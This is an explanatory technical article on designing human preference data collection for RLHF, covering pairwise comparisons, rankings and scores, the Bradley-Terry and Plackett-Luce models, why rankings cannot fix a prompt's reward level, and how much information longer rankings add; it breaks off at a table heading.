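# Collecting human preference rankings: how many items to rank and whether to add scores

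## Preference data formats and the reward learned from them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, now usually a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for a good output, such as a readable summary or a helpful answer. People record which candidate output is better, or how good each one is. A second model, the reward model, learns from these records to score the quality of any response to a prompt. Developers then train the first model to produce responses that score highly, without a person judging each new output.

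The arrangement saves a great deal of human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 judgments, which took under an hour to collect. With so few judgments, each has a large influence on the learned reward. The people collecting them must choose whether to ask for relative orderings or scores, which Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the largest decision in collecting preference data.

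### One prompt, four responses

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long a hard-boiled egg keeps in the fridge, and the developer draws four responses:

- A: "About a week, if you leave it in the shell and chill it within two hours of cooking."
- B: "About a week."
- C: "Eggs last quite a while when you refrigerate them."
- D: "Two months."

An annotator judges responses to a prompt and can record the judgments in several formats. K is the number of responses to one prompt that the annotator judges together.

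| Format | The annotator's task | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison (K = 2) | Say which of two responses is better | A over B |
| Graded comparison (K = 2) | Say which is better and by how much | A over D, "significantly better" |
| Best-of-K choice (here K = 4) | Name only the best response | A |
| Full ranking | Order all K responses from best to worst | A > B > C > D |
| Separate scores | Give each response a number on a fixed scale, here 1 to 5 | A 5, B 4, C 1, D 1 |
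| Ranking with scores | Order the responses and score each one | A > B > C > D; A 5, B 4, C 1, D 1 |

A ranking with scores gives more information than either alone. C and D tie for the lowest score, so only the ranking shows that this annotator prefers a vague answer to a wrong one. The scores show that B is nearly as good as A and far better than C, while the ranking shows only that B falls between them. Data that give only the order are ordinal, and data that also give distances are cardinal.

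The larger formats all contain pairwise comparisons, which developers often extract. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or six in the egg example. The best-of-four choice contains three, because it places A above B, C and D but doesn't order those three. The scores contain five ordered pairs and one tie. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Those pairs all come from one person reading one prompt, so they carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons. For UltraFeedback, a dataset whose scores come from a language model, Lambert describes a recipe that pairs the highest-scored response with a randomly chosen lower-scored one.

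Collections that share a format still differ in how they treat near-ties. Christiano and colleagues let annotators mark two video clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left the incomparable pairs out of the data. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta's annotators had to choose one option and then rate it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Anthropic's early work on its Claude models also ruled out ties, by using an eight-point scale with no middle point.

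A graded comparison and a score can look the same in a data file. In Lambert's example of a five-point comparison scale, 1 means that response A is much better, 3 means a tie, and 5 means that response B is much better. On a five-point scoring scale, 5 is a high rating for a single response. Before using a column of integers from 1 to 5, one has to find out whether the annotators were comparing two responses or scoring one.

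### From records to a number

The usual bridge from a choice to a number is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

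If the four egg answers A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, an annotator prefers A to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731, A to C with probability 0.881, and A to D with probability 0.953. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way. Adding ten to all four rewards would change none of these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by shifting their rewards to a mean of zero.

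The Plackett-Luce model extends the rule to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on down. For responses y₁ to y_K, listed from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}$$

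Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry when K = 2. The formula's first factor alone is the probability of a best-of-K choice.

For the egg answers the exponentials of the rewards are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 11.475. The annotator ranks them A, B, C, D by making three choices:

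- A out of all four: 7.389 / 11.475 = 0.644
- B out of B, C and D: 2.718 / 4.086 = 0.665
- C out of C and D: 1 / 1.368 = 0.731

The ranking therefore has probability 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.313. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so an annotator who ranked at random would produce this one about 4% of the time. It is the most probable order under these rewards, but under the model annotators would still produce a different one more than two-thirds of the time. For example, the order B, A, C, D has probability 0.146. Two annotators who disagree about neighbouring responses may therefore both be ranking properly.

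In real collections nobody knows the rewards, and training runs the calculation backwards. Developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights until the recorded judgments become as probable as possible. For a prompt x with a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, this means minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

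If the reward model currently gives A a reward of 2 and D a reward of −1, a record of "A over D" adds 0.049 to the loss, while a record of "D over A" adds 3.049 and changes the weights much more. The loss from a record that contradicts the model grows without limit as the gap between the two rewards widens, which is a problem when the annotator has simply misclicked. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which limits the loss from any single comparison to about 3.

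In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended the method to large pretrained language models and asked labelers to choose the best of four responses. Each record (x, y₀, y₁, y₂, y₃, b) contains the prompt, the four responses and the index of the chosen one. To fit the reward model, they replaced σ with the first Plackett-Luce factor.

Both models make assumptions that people may not satisfy. They reduce everything an annotator cares about to one number. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things this number compresses. Plackett-Luce also assumes that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other responses are shown. Lambert warns in his book that letting people choose among more than two options may change the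 results. If so, a best-of-four choice and a set of pairwise comparisons will lead to somewhat different rewards for the same four responses.

### How developers use the reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the quantity they maximised was

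$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where ρ is the starting model, π the model in training and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps to keep the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model learned, since outside that range its numbers mean little.

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the language model. For Llama 2, Meta's researchers also trained the model on the highest-reward responses, a procedure known as rejection sampling.

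Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself, with β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) as the reward, so that training on each comparison makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Annotators can do the same work for DPO as for reward modelling. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using the same kind of graded pairs for both, keeping only the pairs with the two strongest grades in each case.

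### What developers have collected, and why

Most published human preference datasets use pairs, or a format that developers convert into pairs. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) is an exception because it collected both rankings and scores, from more than 13,500 volunteers.

| Collection | K | Judgment | Scores | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, clips of robots and games | 2 | Better clip, "equal" or "cannot compare" | None | People give consistent comparisons more easily than consistent scores |
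| Ziegler and colleagues, story continuations and summaries | 4 | Best response | None | Four options spread the cost of reading the prompt; absolute numbers came out inconsistent |
| *Llama 2*, chat | 2 | Better response | Four grades of preference; a safety label on the safety data | Pairs maximise the diversity of prompts |
| Kilcher and colleagues, chat | 2 or more | Full ranking | Five-point scores on several criteria | Ranking helps to identify the best replies; scores serve later analysis |
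| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, chat | 2 | Better response | Four grades of preference | Follows Llama 2 |

Preference datasets vary widely in size. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on their robot tasks. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 best-of-four choices to teach a writing style and 60,000 to teach summarization. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons of its own for Llama 2.

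Ziegler's team wanted more responses per prompt and Meta's wanted more prompts, a difference that may come down to the length of the texts. *Llama 2* gives average lengths for several datasets in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. In an OpenAI collection of summary comparisons, the prompt averages 336 tokens and a response 35, so an annotator who judges four summaries instead of two reads about 476 tokens instead of 406, or 17% more. In Meta's chat data, the prompt averages 31 tokens and a response 234, so going from two responses to four nearly doubles the reading, from about 500 tokens to 968, even before counting earlier turns of the conversation. Reading is only part of the work of judging, but these figures suggest that ranking more responses per prompt adds much less work for summaries than for chat. Meta's researchers called other schemes worth considering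 and left them to future work.

The two earliest collections made an influential case against scores, but on little evidence. Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to be consistent with comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues make a similar remark about early experiments in a footnote, but neither paper includes a measurement of human consistency. Christiano and colleagues also tested simulated annotators, who either compared two clips or reported each clip's true total reward. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. The simulated scores contained no human error, so the result on the robot tasks cannot show that people score badly. The researchers attribute that result to wide variation in the scale of the rewards, which made them hard to predict as raw numbers.

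More recent datasets were built with closer attention to whose preferences they contain. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) consists of ratings, with an average of 1,430.9 per language model, and each participant rated 13.9 different models on average. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset after experiments in which the usual way of collecting preferences missed some of them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), from NVIDIA, contains human preferences across a range of tasks and languages.

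Leading developers disclose little about how they collect preference data today. Lambert writes that, as of September 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them, and that NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is the largest recent release of human preferences for models. He adds that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest systems. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, describes how Meta used its preference data for Llama 2 and reports no related information in follow-up work. That is too severe if it includes Llama 3, for which Meta published the grades, the way it sampled responses and the rule for discarding weak preferences. Still, designers can find very little about current frontier practice to copy, and the prevalence of pairs in the public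 record is weak evidence that they are the best choice.

### Three meanings of "average score"

An "average score" in a preference dataset can be a mean over annotators, over criteria or over the responses to a prompt.

Suppose three annotators give response B scores of 5, 4 and 3. Their mean of 4 estimates how people like them judge B, and more annotators would make the estimate steadier. But the mean can hide disagreement. Scores of 5, 5 and 2 also average 4, even though one person was dissatisfied. Rankings from several people must also be combined, but they have no obvious mean. Kilcher and colleagues used a variant of Tideman's method, a voting procedure that builds a joint ranking from the majority preferences between pairs of items.

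A mean over criteria combines several scores for the same response. If one annotator gives B a 5 for accuracy and a 2 for completeness, the mean is 3.5, which counts the two criteria equally. Equal weighting can reward bad qualities. The OpenAssistant volunteers scored messages for creativity, quality, humour, helpfulness, violence and rudeness, and a plain mean of those six would raise a reply's score for being violent. Meta's researchers avoided weighting helpfulness against safety at this stage by training a separate reward model for each.

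The mean score of the responses to a prompt shows how well the sampled models answered it. For the egg question, the mean is (5 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.75. Subtracting it from each score gives 2.25, 1.25, −1.75 and −1.75, which preserves the differences between responses. A ranking doesn't record the mean, since four excellent answers and four terrible ones can both be ranked A, B, C, D. A Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model can't recover it from comparisons within a prompt either, because adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change the probabilities.

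## Deciding what the reward must represent: order, gaps or level

A reward can represent the order of a prompt's responses (which is better), the gaps between them (how far apart they are) and their level (how good they are overall, measured by their mean score). If the four egg answers have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their order is A, B, C, D, consecutive answers are 1 apart, and their level is 0.5. A designer has to know which of these the reward model must represent, because most formats don't capture all three.

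| Judgments collected | Order | Gaps | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error-free ranking per prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Many comparisons or rankings, with human disagreement | Yes | Yes, if the disagreement follows the assumed pattern | No |
| Graded comparisons | Yes | Roughly | No |
| Mean score of a prompt's responses | No | No | Yes |
| A score for each response | Yes, except for ties | Yes, if a point means the same everywhere | Yes, on the same condition |
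| Comparisons between responses to different prompts | Yes | As for other comparisons | Relative to other prompts |

### Why a longer ranking does not fix the level

Take a reward r and add an amount b(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for every response to prompt x. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the annotator's k-th choice then has the probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)+b(x)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)+b(x)}} = \frac{e^{b(x)}\,e^{r(x,y_k)}}{e^{b(x)}\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}} = \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

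The factor e^{b(x)} cancels at every choice, so the probability of the whole ranking stays the same for any K. The same holds for pairwise comparisons and best-of-K choices, which are special cases of the formula. Rankings for 100,000 prompts leave 100,000 unknown constants, whether annotators ranked two responses per prompt or twenty. A trained reward model still gives each prompt some level, but that level comes from the network's starting weights and how it generalises, not from the annotators' rankings.

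Neither whole rankings nor pairwise comparisons can determine the absolute level of reward. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, wrongly claims that pairwise models learn only differences in reward, while models trained on whole rankings "learn absolute reward scale". Roitman makes this claim when introducing the Plackett-Luce formula, in which a constant added to every reward cancels, and notes in the same chapter that raw rewards can have an arbitrary scale and offset. If "scale" means the size of the gaps, rankings do carry information about it, but so do pairwise comparisons.

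A single ranking contains no margins between items, and only how often people reverse the order can reveal them. Yet Roitman also says that rankings capture relative margins, as does *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which makes no claim about an absolute scale.

### Why reinforcement learning ignores the level

The unknown constants do no harm to the best policy, where a policy is a language model's set of probabilities for its possible responses. Averaged over prompts and responses, the penalised reward from the previous section is

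$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where KL is the average of log(π/ρ) over the policy's responses. Adding b(x) to the reward raises J by the average of b(x), which is the same for every policy, so the policy that was best before is still best. One can also see this from the solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\rho(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

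The new factor e^{b(x)/β} appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward, and adding the same amount to every response's reward doesn't change which one that is. Best-of-n sampling is unaffected for the same reason.

Unlike the level, the gaps between rewards affect the penalised policy. Suppose the starting model gives each egg answer 25% of the time, and β is 1. The best policy then gives A 64% of the time, B 24%, C 9% and D 3%. If B's reward were 1.9 instead of 1, the order would stay the same, but A's share would fall to 48% and B's would rise to 43%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only to preserve the order of the true rewards, because its purpose is to identify good responses. Preserving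 the order is enough for best-of-n sampling, but not for training with a penalty.

The argument about b(x) assumes one reward per response. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) instead fits the Plackett-Luce model to ranked segments of a simulated agent's behaviour, and sums the rewards at each step to get a segment's reward. If the segments have the same length, adding a constant c to the reward at every step doesn't change the model's ranking probabilities. It can still change the best policy if the agent controls how long an episode lasts, because a positive c favours longer episodes and a negative c favours shorter ones.

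Some training algorithms deliberately remove the level. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws several responses to a prompt and replaces each reward with (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting μ cancels b(x). Dividing by σ also removes the overall size of the gaps, so rewards of 10 and 0 on one prompt and 2 and 0 on another both become +1 and −1. A developer who collected data to make gaps comparable between prompts would lose that comparability at this step.

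The level can still add noise if the algorithm subtracts the mean reward of a whole training batch, as in the formula Roitman gives for a variant called CISPO. With those two prompts in one batch, the mean reward is 3. The better response to the second prompt has a reward of 2, which is below the mean, so training makes that response less likely. These errors cancel over many samples, because shifting the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount has no effect on average, but they make each training step less reliable.

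### What the level is for

The average score of a prompt's responses therefore does not affect the target of reinforcement learning, but it matters when someone compares a reward with a fixed threshold. Suppose a chatbot shows a response only if its reward is above 0, and the reward model happens to add 3 to every reward for the egg question and subtract 3 from every reward for a medical question. The wrong egg answer D goes from −1 to 2, so the chatbot shows it. A good medical answer goes from 2 to −1, so the chatbot withholds it. Filtering a dataset by reward has the same problem, because the filter partly selects prompts whose rewards were shifted up instead of good responses.

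Reward centring, a common step in training, doesn't solve this. Roitman describes a version that subtracts the average reward of the policy's own responses to the prompt, and a software option that penalises the reward model for average rewards other than zero. Both set the level by convention to stabilise training. A reward above zero then means that the response is better than usual for that prompt, though the usual response may be terrible.

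The level also shows when every response is bad. Best-of-n sampling returns the least bad response even then, and a ranking doesn't reveal the problem. A developer who saw a low average score would know to find better candidates or write a good response by hand. If the only decision is whether to answer at all, annotators can rank a fallback such as "I don't know" along with the responses, which takes less work than scoring them. Any response ranked below the fallback is worse than no answer.

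### How choice frequencies become gaps

To find a gap, the Bradley-Terry model uses p, the share of judgments in which people prefer A to B. Solving its formula for the difference in reward gives

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A share of 73% implies a gap of 1, 88% a gap of 2, and 99% a gap of 4.6. If everyone always prefers A, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the learned gap depends on when the developer stops training or how strongly they penalise large rewards.

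People rarely judge the same two responses often enough to measure what share prefer each one. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, where 130 language models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so the reward model must combine evidence from similar pairs. If accurate answers beat vague ones in 88% of the pairs that the reward model treats as similar, it learns a reward gap of about 2 for those pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that a simple neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the true reward is smooth enough.

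Turning those probabilities into gaps also requires an assumption about why people disagree. In Sun and colleagues' account of Bradley-Terry, each response has a fixed utility, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, which is the same for all prompts and responses. If these differences are s times as large on some prompt, the probability of preferring response A to B is σ((u_A − u_B)/s), where u is utility and s is the noise scale.

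Suppose two answers to a medical question have utilities of 10 and 0, with a noise scale of 5, while two birthday rhymes have utilities of 2 and 0, with a noise scale of 1. Dividing each gap by its noise scale gives 2, so 88% of people prefer the better response in both cases. The Bradley-Terry model therefore assigns both pairs a gap of 2, although improving the medical answer is worth five times as much. More comparisons only make the 88% estimate more precise. Longer rankings don't help either, because the noise scale divides every gap within a prompt by the same number. Sun and colleagues note that such constants can be absorbed into the utilities, which is harmless only if all prompts share the same constant.

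The noise scale can easily differ in practice. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious typo, so a trivial fault might produce a share of 99% and a gap of 4.6. If most annotators miss a dangerous error in a dose, the share might be 55% and the gap 0.2. In these cases the learned gap measures how easy the difference is to see rather than how much it matters.

The inferred gap also depends on the distribution assumed for the differences in bias. A 99% preference implies a gap 2.3 times as large as an 88% preference does if the distribution is logistic, as in Bradley-Terry, and 2.0 times as large if it is normal, as in Thurstone's 1927 model. This choice matters less than a varying noise scale, but comparisons of the same two responses cannot show which distribution is right.

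### When one model must serve many prompts

A developer who could choose the response to each prompt separately would need only the order of the responses. But a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change that improves some answers may worsen others. Whether the change is worth making depends on the sum, over prompts, of the new response's reward minus the old one's. That sum depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, but not on b(x), which cancels.

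Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how much a developer can lose by knowing only the order of responses. They treat a pretrained language model as a fixed set of m circuits, each of which can produce a response to any query. The model maps a query to an internal representation, then maps that representation to one circuit or to probabilities for several. Training after pretraining can change both mappings but can't create new circuits. The aim is to maximize average utility over all queries. Given unlimited data, standard reinforcement learning would reach the best available model even if the observations of utility were noisy.

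Zhao and colleagues replace those observations with a labeler who never errs and who can compare the responses of any two circuits to any query. Their first example has three queries, three circuits and only one representation, so the model can't tell the queries apart and must use the same circuit for all of them. The following utilities fit the example:

| Circuit | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
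|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier result that standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule when it pools cases it can't distinguish. The rule would choose F, although H has the highest total. H is a compromise candidate that is good on every query but never the best.

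A different voting rule would not solve the problem. If H's utility were 0.1 on every query, the three rankings would be the same, but H's total would be 0.3 and F would be the right choice. A method that uses only rankings must give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot be right in both.

### The lower bound

The main theorem extends this to every pretrained model and every training method. For each combination, there are utilities for which the best available model's average utility is at least c√m times the trained model's, where c is a constant. The result holds when queries far outnumber circuits and representations, even if the circuits' utilities sum to 1 on every query.

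A simplified case with 100 circuits and one representation shows how the proof works. The queries fall into ten equal groups. Circuit 1 gives the best response in group 1, circuit 2 in group 2, and so on, with the remaining circuits in each group ranked in numerical order. The training method uses these rankings to assign probabilities to the circuits. At least one of the ten leading circuits must get a probability of 10% or less.

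In the worst case that the rankings allow, the neglected circuit's response is worth almost 1 in the group it leads, and all other responses in that group are worth almost nothing. In the other nine groups, every response is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the order. The trained model's average utility is then at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. Always using the neglected circuit would give 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, or 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 circuits and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of 51.

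Real models can tell some queries apart, so Zhao and colleagues assign queries to groups at random. They prove that some assignment mixes the groups almost evenly within the representations, whichever allowed mapping training produces. The argument for one representation then applies to each of them.

The theorem still applies when annotators rank more items, because its labeler already compares every pair of circuits on every query, which amounts to ranking all m of them. An annotator who ranks four or nine responses gives only part of that information.

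Noise in people's choices can help, because it lets Bradley-Terry infer gaps. Zhu and colleagues' favourable results for RLHF assume that choice probabilities depend on utility through the exponential form σ(u_A − u_B). Zhao and colleagues show that the problem returns with a different link. If people choose A with probability u_A/(u_A + u_B), the possible loss grows in proportion to m rather than its square root. Here the utilities no longer have to add up to 1 on each query.

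The reason is again the cancelling constant. Under this rule, utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a preference of 90%, and so do utilities of 0.09 and 0.01, though the first gap is ten times as large. Writing u = e^r turns the rule into the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, and adding b(x) to r multiplies every utility for that prompt by e^{b(x)}. The two rules fit any set of choices equally well. The comparisons are enough if the developer wants to add up r across prompts, but not if the developer wants to add up e^r. Comparisons within a prompt cannot show whether r or e^r is the right quantity to add up.

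### How much cardinal data would help

Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of cardinal data, such as a flag on especially poor responses or a measure of how strong a preference is. They cite a theorem from voting theory showing that a rule called Acceptable Range Voting keeps the loss within a constant factor, using a number of utility questions proportional to log² m. They do not say whether this number is per query or in total, but it is almost certainly per query, because a fixed total spread over millions of queries would leave most of them with only a ranking.

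On that reading, the saving is large only when there are many options. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, log² m is 177 for 10,000 circuits, or less than 2% of them. For 100 circuits it is 44, and for four responses it is 4, which means scoring all of them. The theorem therefore does not support scoring only a small share of the responses in an ordinary ranking task. It also assumes that each score equals the true utility, but human scores contain errors. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design cardinal questions that are good enough in practice.

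Zhao and colleagues also suggest a less demanding option, in which annotators declare a tie unless one response is much better. This keeps many trivial differences from outweighing a few important ones. They expect it to work only where success is close to all-or-nothing, as when an answer is either correct or incorrect.

### How far the model applies to real training

The lower bound is a worst case. Bad utilities exist for every training method, and the proof constructs them from a circuit that the trained model neglects. The bound doesn't estimate the loss for the utilities that people actually have. If the gaps on different prompts are of similar size, the loss from choosing by order will usually be small.

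The result also depends on how often the language model has to treat different queries alike. A model that could tell every query apart would use the best circuit for each, and the order would be enough. The full bound is the smaller of √m and a second quantity, which shrinks as the number of representations and possible mappings grows relative to the number of queries. Larger models probably have more circuits and distinguish more queries, so the theorem doesn't predict whether scale makes the problem better or worse. Nobody knows m for a real language model. The idea that training only redirects existing circuits is also a simplification. Zhao and colleagues support it with findings such as the success of reinforcement learning on a single example, but acknowledge that the question is under debate.

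Their closest link to practice is an experiment on backtracking, in which a language model stops to check or correct its reasoning. They took questions from MATH and LiveBench and drew ten responses to each question from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Where possible, they picked two correct responses, one with backtracking and one without (the direct response), and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro which was better. With standard labeling instructions, it preferred the direct response in 78% of the MATH pairs and the backtracking response in 22%. For LiveBench, the figures were 52% and 41%. With brief instructions, it preferred the direct response in 94% of the MATH pairs and 70% of the LiveBench pairs.

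Length explains part of this, because the main test compared the shortest direct response with the longest backtracking one. When both responses were the shortest of their kind, the direct one still won 72% and 56% of the time with standard instructions. The LiveBench margins are too small to support Zhao and colleagues' claim that the judge disfavoured backtracking in a substantial majority of cases "across the board".

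The experiment also leaves out questions that only the backtracking style gets right, because both responses were always correct. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, and a direct style gets 80 of 100 questions right. A backtracking style gets all 100 right but loses 0.05 on each for being less pleasant to read. The direct style wins 80 of the 100 comparisons, but its total utility is 80 and the backtracking style's is 95. The backtracking style would then be a compromise candidate. The experiment supports only part of this example, that backtracking loses by a small margin when both styles succeed. It used a language model in place of human annotators and didn't train anything on the preferences, so it can't show how much utility RLHF loses in this way.

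Given the theorem, rankings may be enough if the stakes are similar across prompts or if annotators' disagreement reflects the differences well. If a few prompts matter far more than the rest and disagreement doesn't reflect this, the designer of the collection needs other information about the gaps.

### Linking prompts without scores

Annotators can provide some of that information by comparing responses to different prompts. They might judge whether egg answer B serves its question better than a certain poem serves the request for it. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of preferring the first is

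$$\sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1) + b(x_1) - r(x_2,y_2) - b(x_2)\big)$$

The two constants cancel only if they are equal, so these judgments provide information about differences in level. If comparisons connect all the prompts, directly or through other prompts, only one constant remains undetermined for the whole dataset. Connecting N prompts takes at least N − 1 comparisons between prompts, and more in practice because each judgment is noisy. The developer must still decide what reward is good enough, but can then use the same threshold for every prompt.

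Cross-prompt comparisons can also show which gap is larger, even without noise. If people rank the good medical answer above the good rhyme and the poor medical answer below the poor rhyme, the medical gap is larger because it contains the rhyme gap. When the two ranges only partly overlap, the order doesn't show which gap is larger.

Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt, and argue that cross-prompt comparisons train better reward models. They ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models, two datasets and several ways of pairing responses. They set the level of annotation noise themselves, so the results don't show how reliably people make cross-prompt comparisons. Comparing an answer about eggs with a poem requires a common standard for both, and the need for one also makes scoring difficult.

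Such data are also called joint preferences, because the annotator judges each prompt and response together. A designer who cares only about gaps could instead ask annotators to choose between the good medical answer with the poor rhyme and the poor medical answer with the good rhyme. Both options contain both prompts, so the levels cancel and the choice shows which improvement matters more. Whitfill and Slocum value improvements more directly, by asking people what they would pay.

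Cross-prompt comparisons are much easier to try in chat than in summarization, because the extra reading depends on the length of the prompts. With the average lengths from Meta's chat data, the annotator reads about 530 tokens instead of 499, or 6% more. For OpenAI's summaries, the annotator reads 742 instead of 406, or 83% more, because the second prompt is another long text.

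## Choosing how many items to rank: what a longer ranking adds statistically

The information a ranking gives about the rewards grows only roughly in proportion to K, the number of items ranked, while the number of pairs it implies grows with the square of K. Longer rankings still have an advantage over pairs, but it is much smaller than you would expect from counting the implied pairs.

### Why six implied pairs are not six observations

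Suppose an annotator ranks the egg answers A, B, C, D. Once A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C, so comparing A with C adds no information. If the annotator instead compared each of the six pairs separately, the results could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways. A ranking allows only 24 of them, because the other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

A ranking of K responses has K! possible orders, so it can carry at most log₂(K!) bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The limit is 4.6 bits for four responses and 18.5 bits for nine. Independent comparisons of every pair could carry up to 6 bits for four responses and 36 bits for nine.

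The implied pairs also share the annotator's mistakes. Someone who misreads C carries the error into all three pairs that contain C. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) describes an equivalent form of the Plackett-Luce model in which the annotator forms a private value for each response, equal to its reward plus a random amount, and sorts the responses by value. If A, B and C are equally good, annotators rank A above C half the time. But those who rank A above B also rank A above C two-thirds of the time, because ranking A above B suggests that their private value for A was high.

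Bits are a poor unit for planning because they depend on the number of possible rankings, not on how much evidence a ranking gives about the rewards. An annotator who orders four responses at random, without reading them, also produces 4.6 bits.

### Measuring a ranking in pair equivalents

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. Doubling it halves the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have. A pair equivalent is the Fisher information in one independent comparison of two equally good responses.

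When an annotator picks one of m responses, the log-probability of picking response i is r_i − log Σ_j e^{r_j}. Taking the second derivative with respect to r_i and changing the sign gives p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability of picking i. The total over all m responses is

$$I_m = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(1-p_i) = 1-\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i^2$$

If the responses are equally good, every p_i is 1/m and the total is 1 − 1/m, or 1/2 for a pair. A Plackett-Luce ranking consists of a choice among K responses, then among K − 1, and so on down to two, so its information is

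$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big) = K - H_K, \qquad H_K = 1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{K}$$

A single pair contributes 1/2, so a ranking of K responses is equivalent to 2(K − H_K) pairs. For four responses, the three choices contribute 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which add up to 1.917, equivalent to 3.83 pairs.

| K | Implied pairs | Maximum bits | Full ranking, pair equivalents | Best-of-K choice, pair equivalents | Full ranking, per response |
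|---|---|---|---|---|---|
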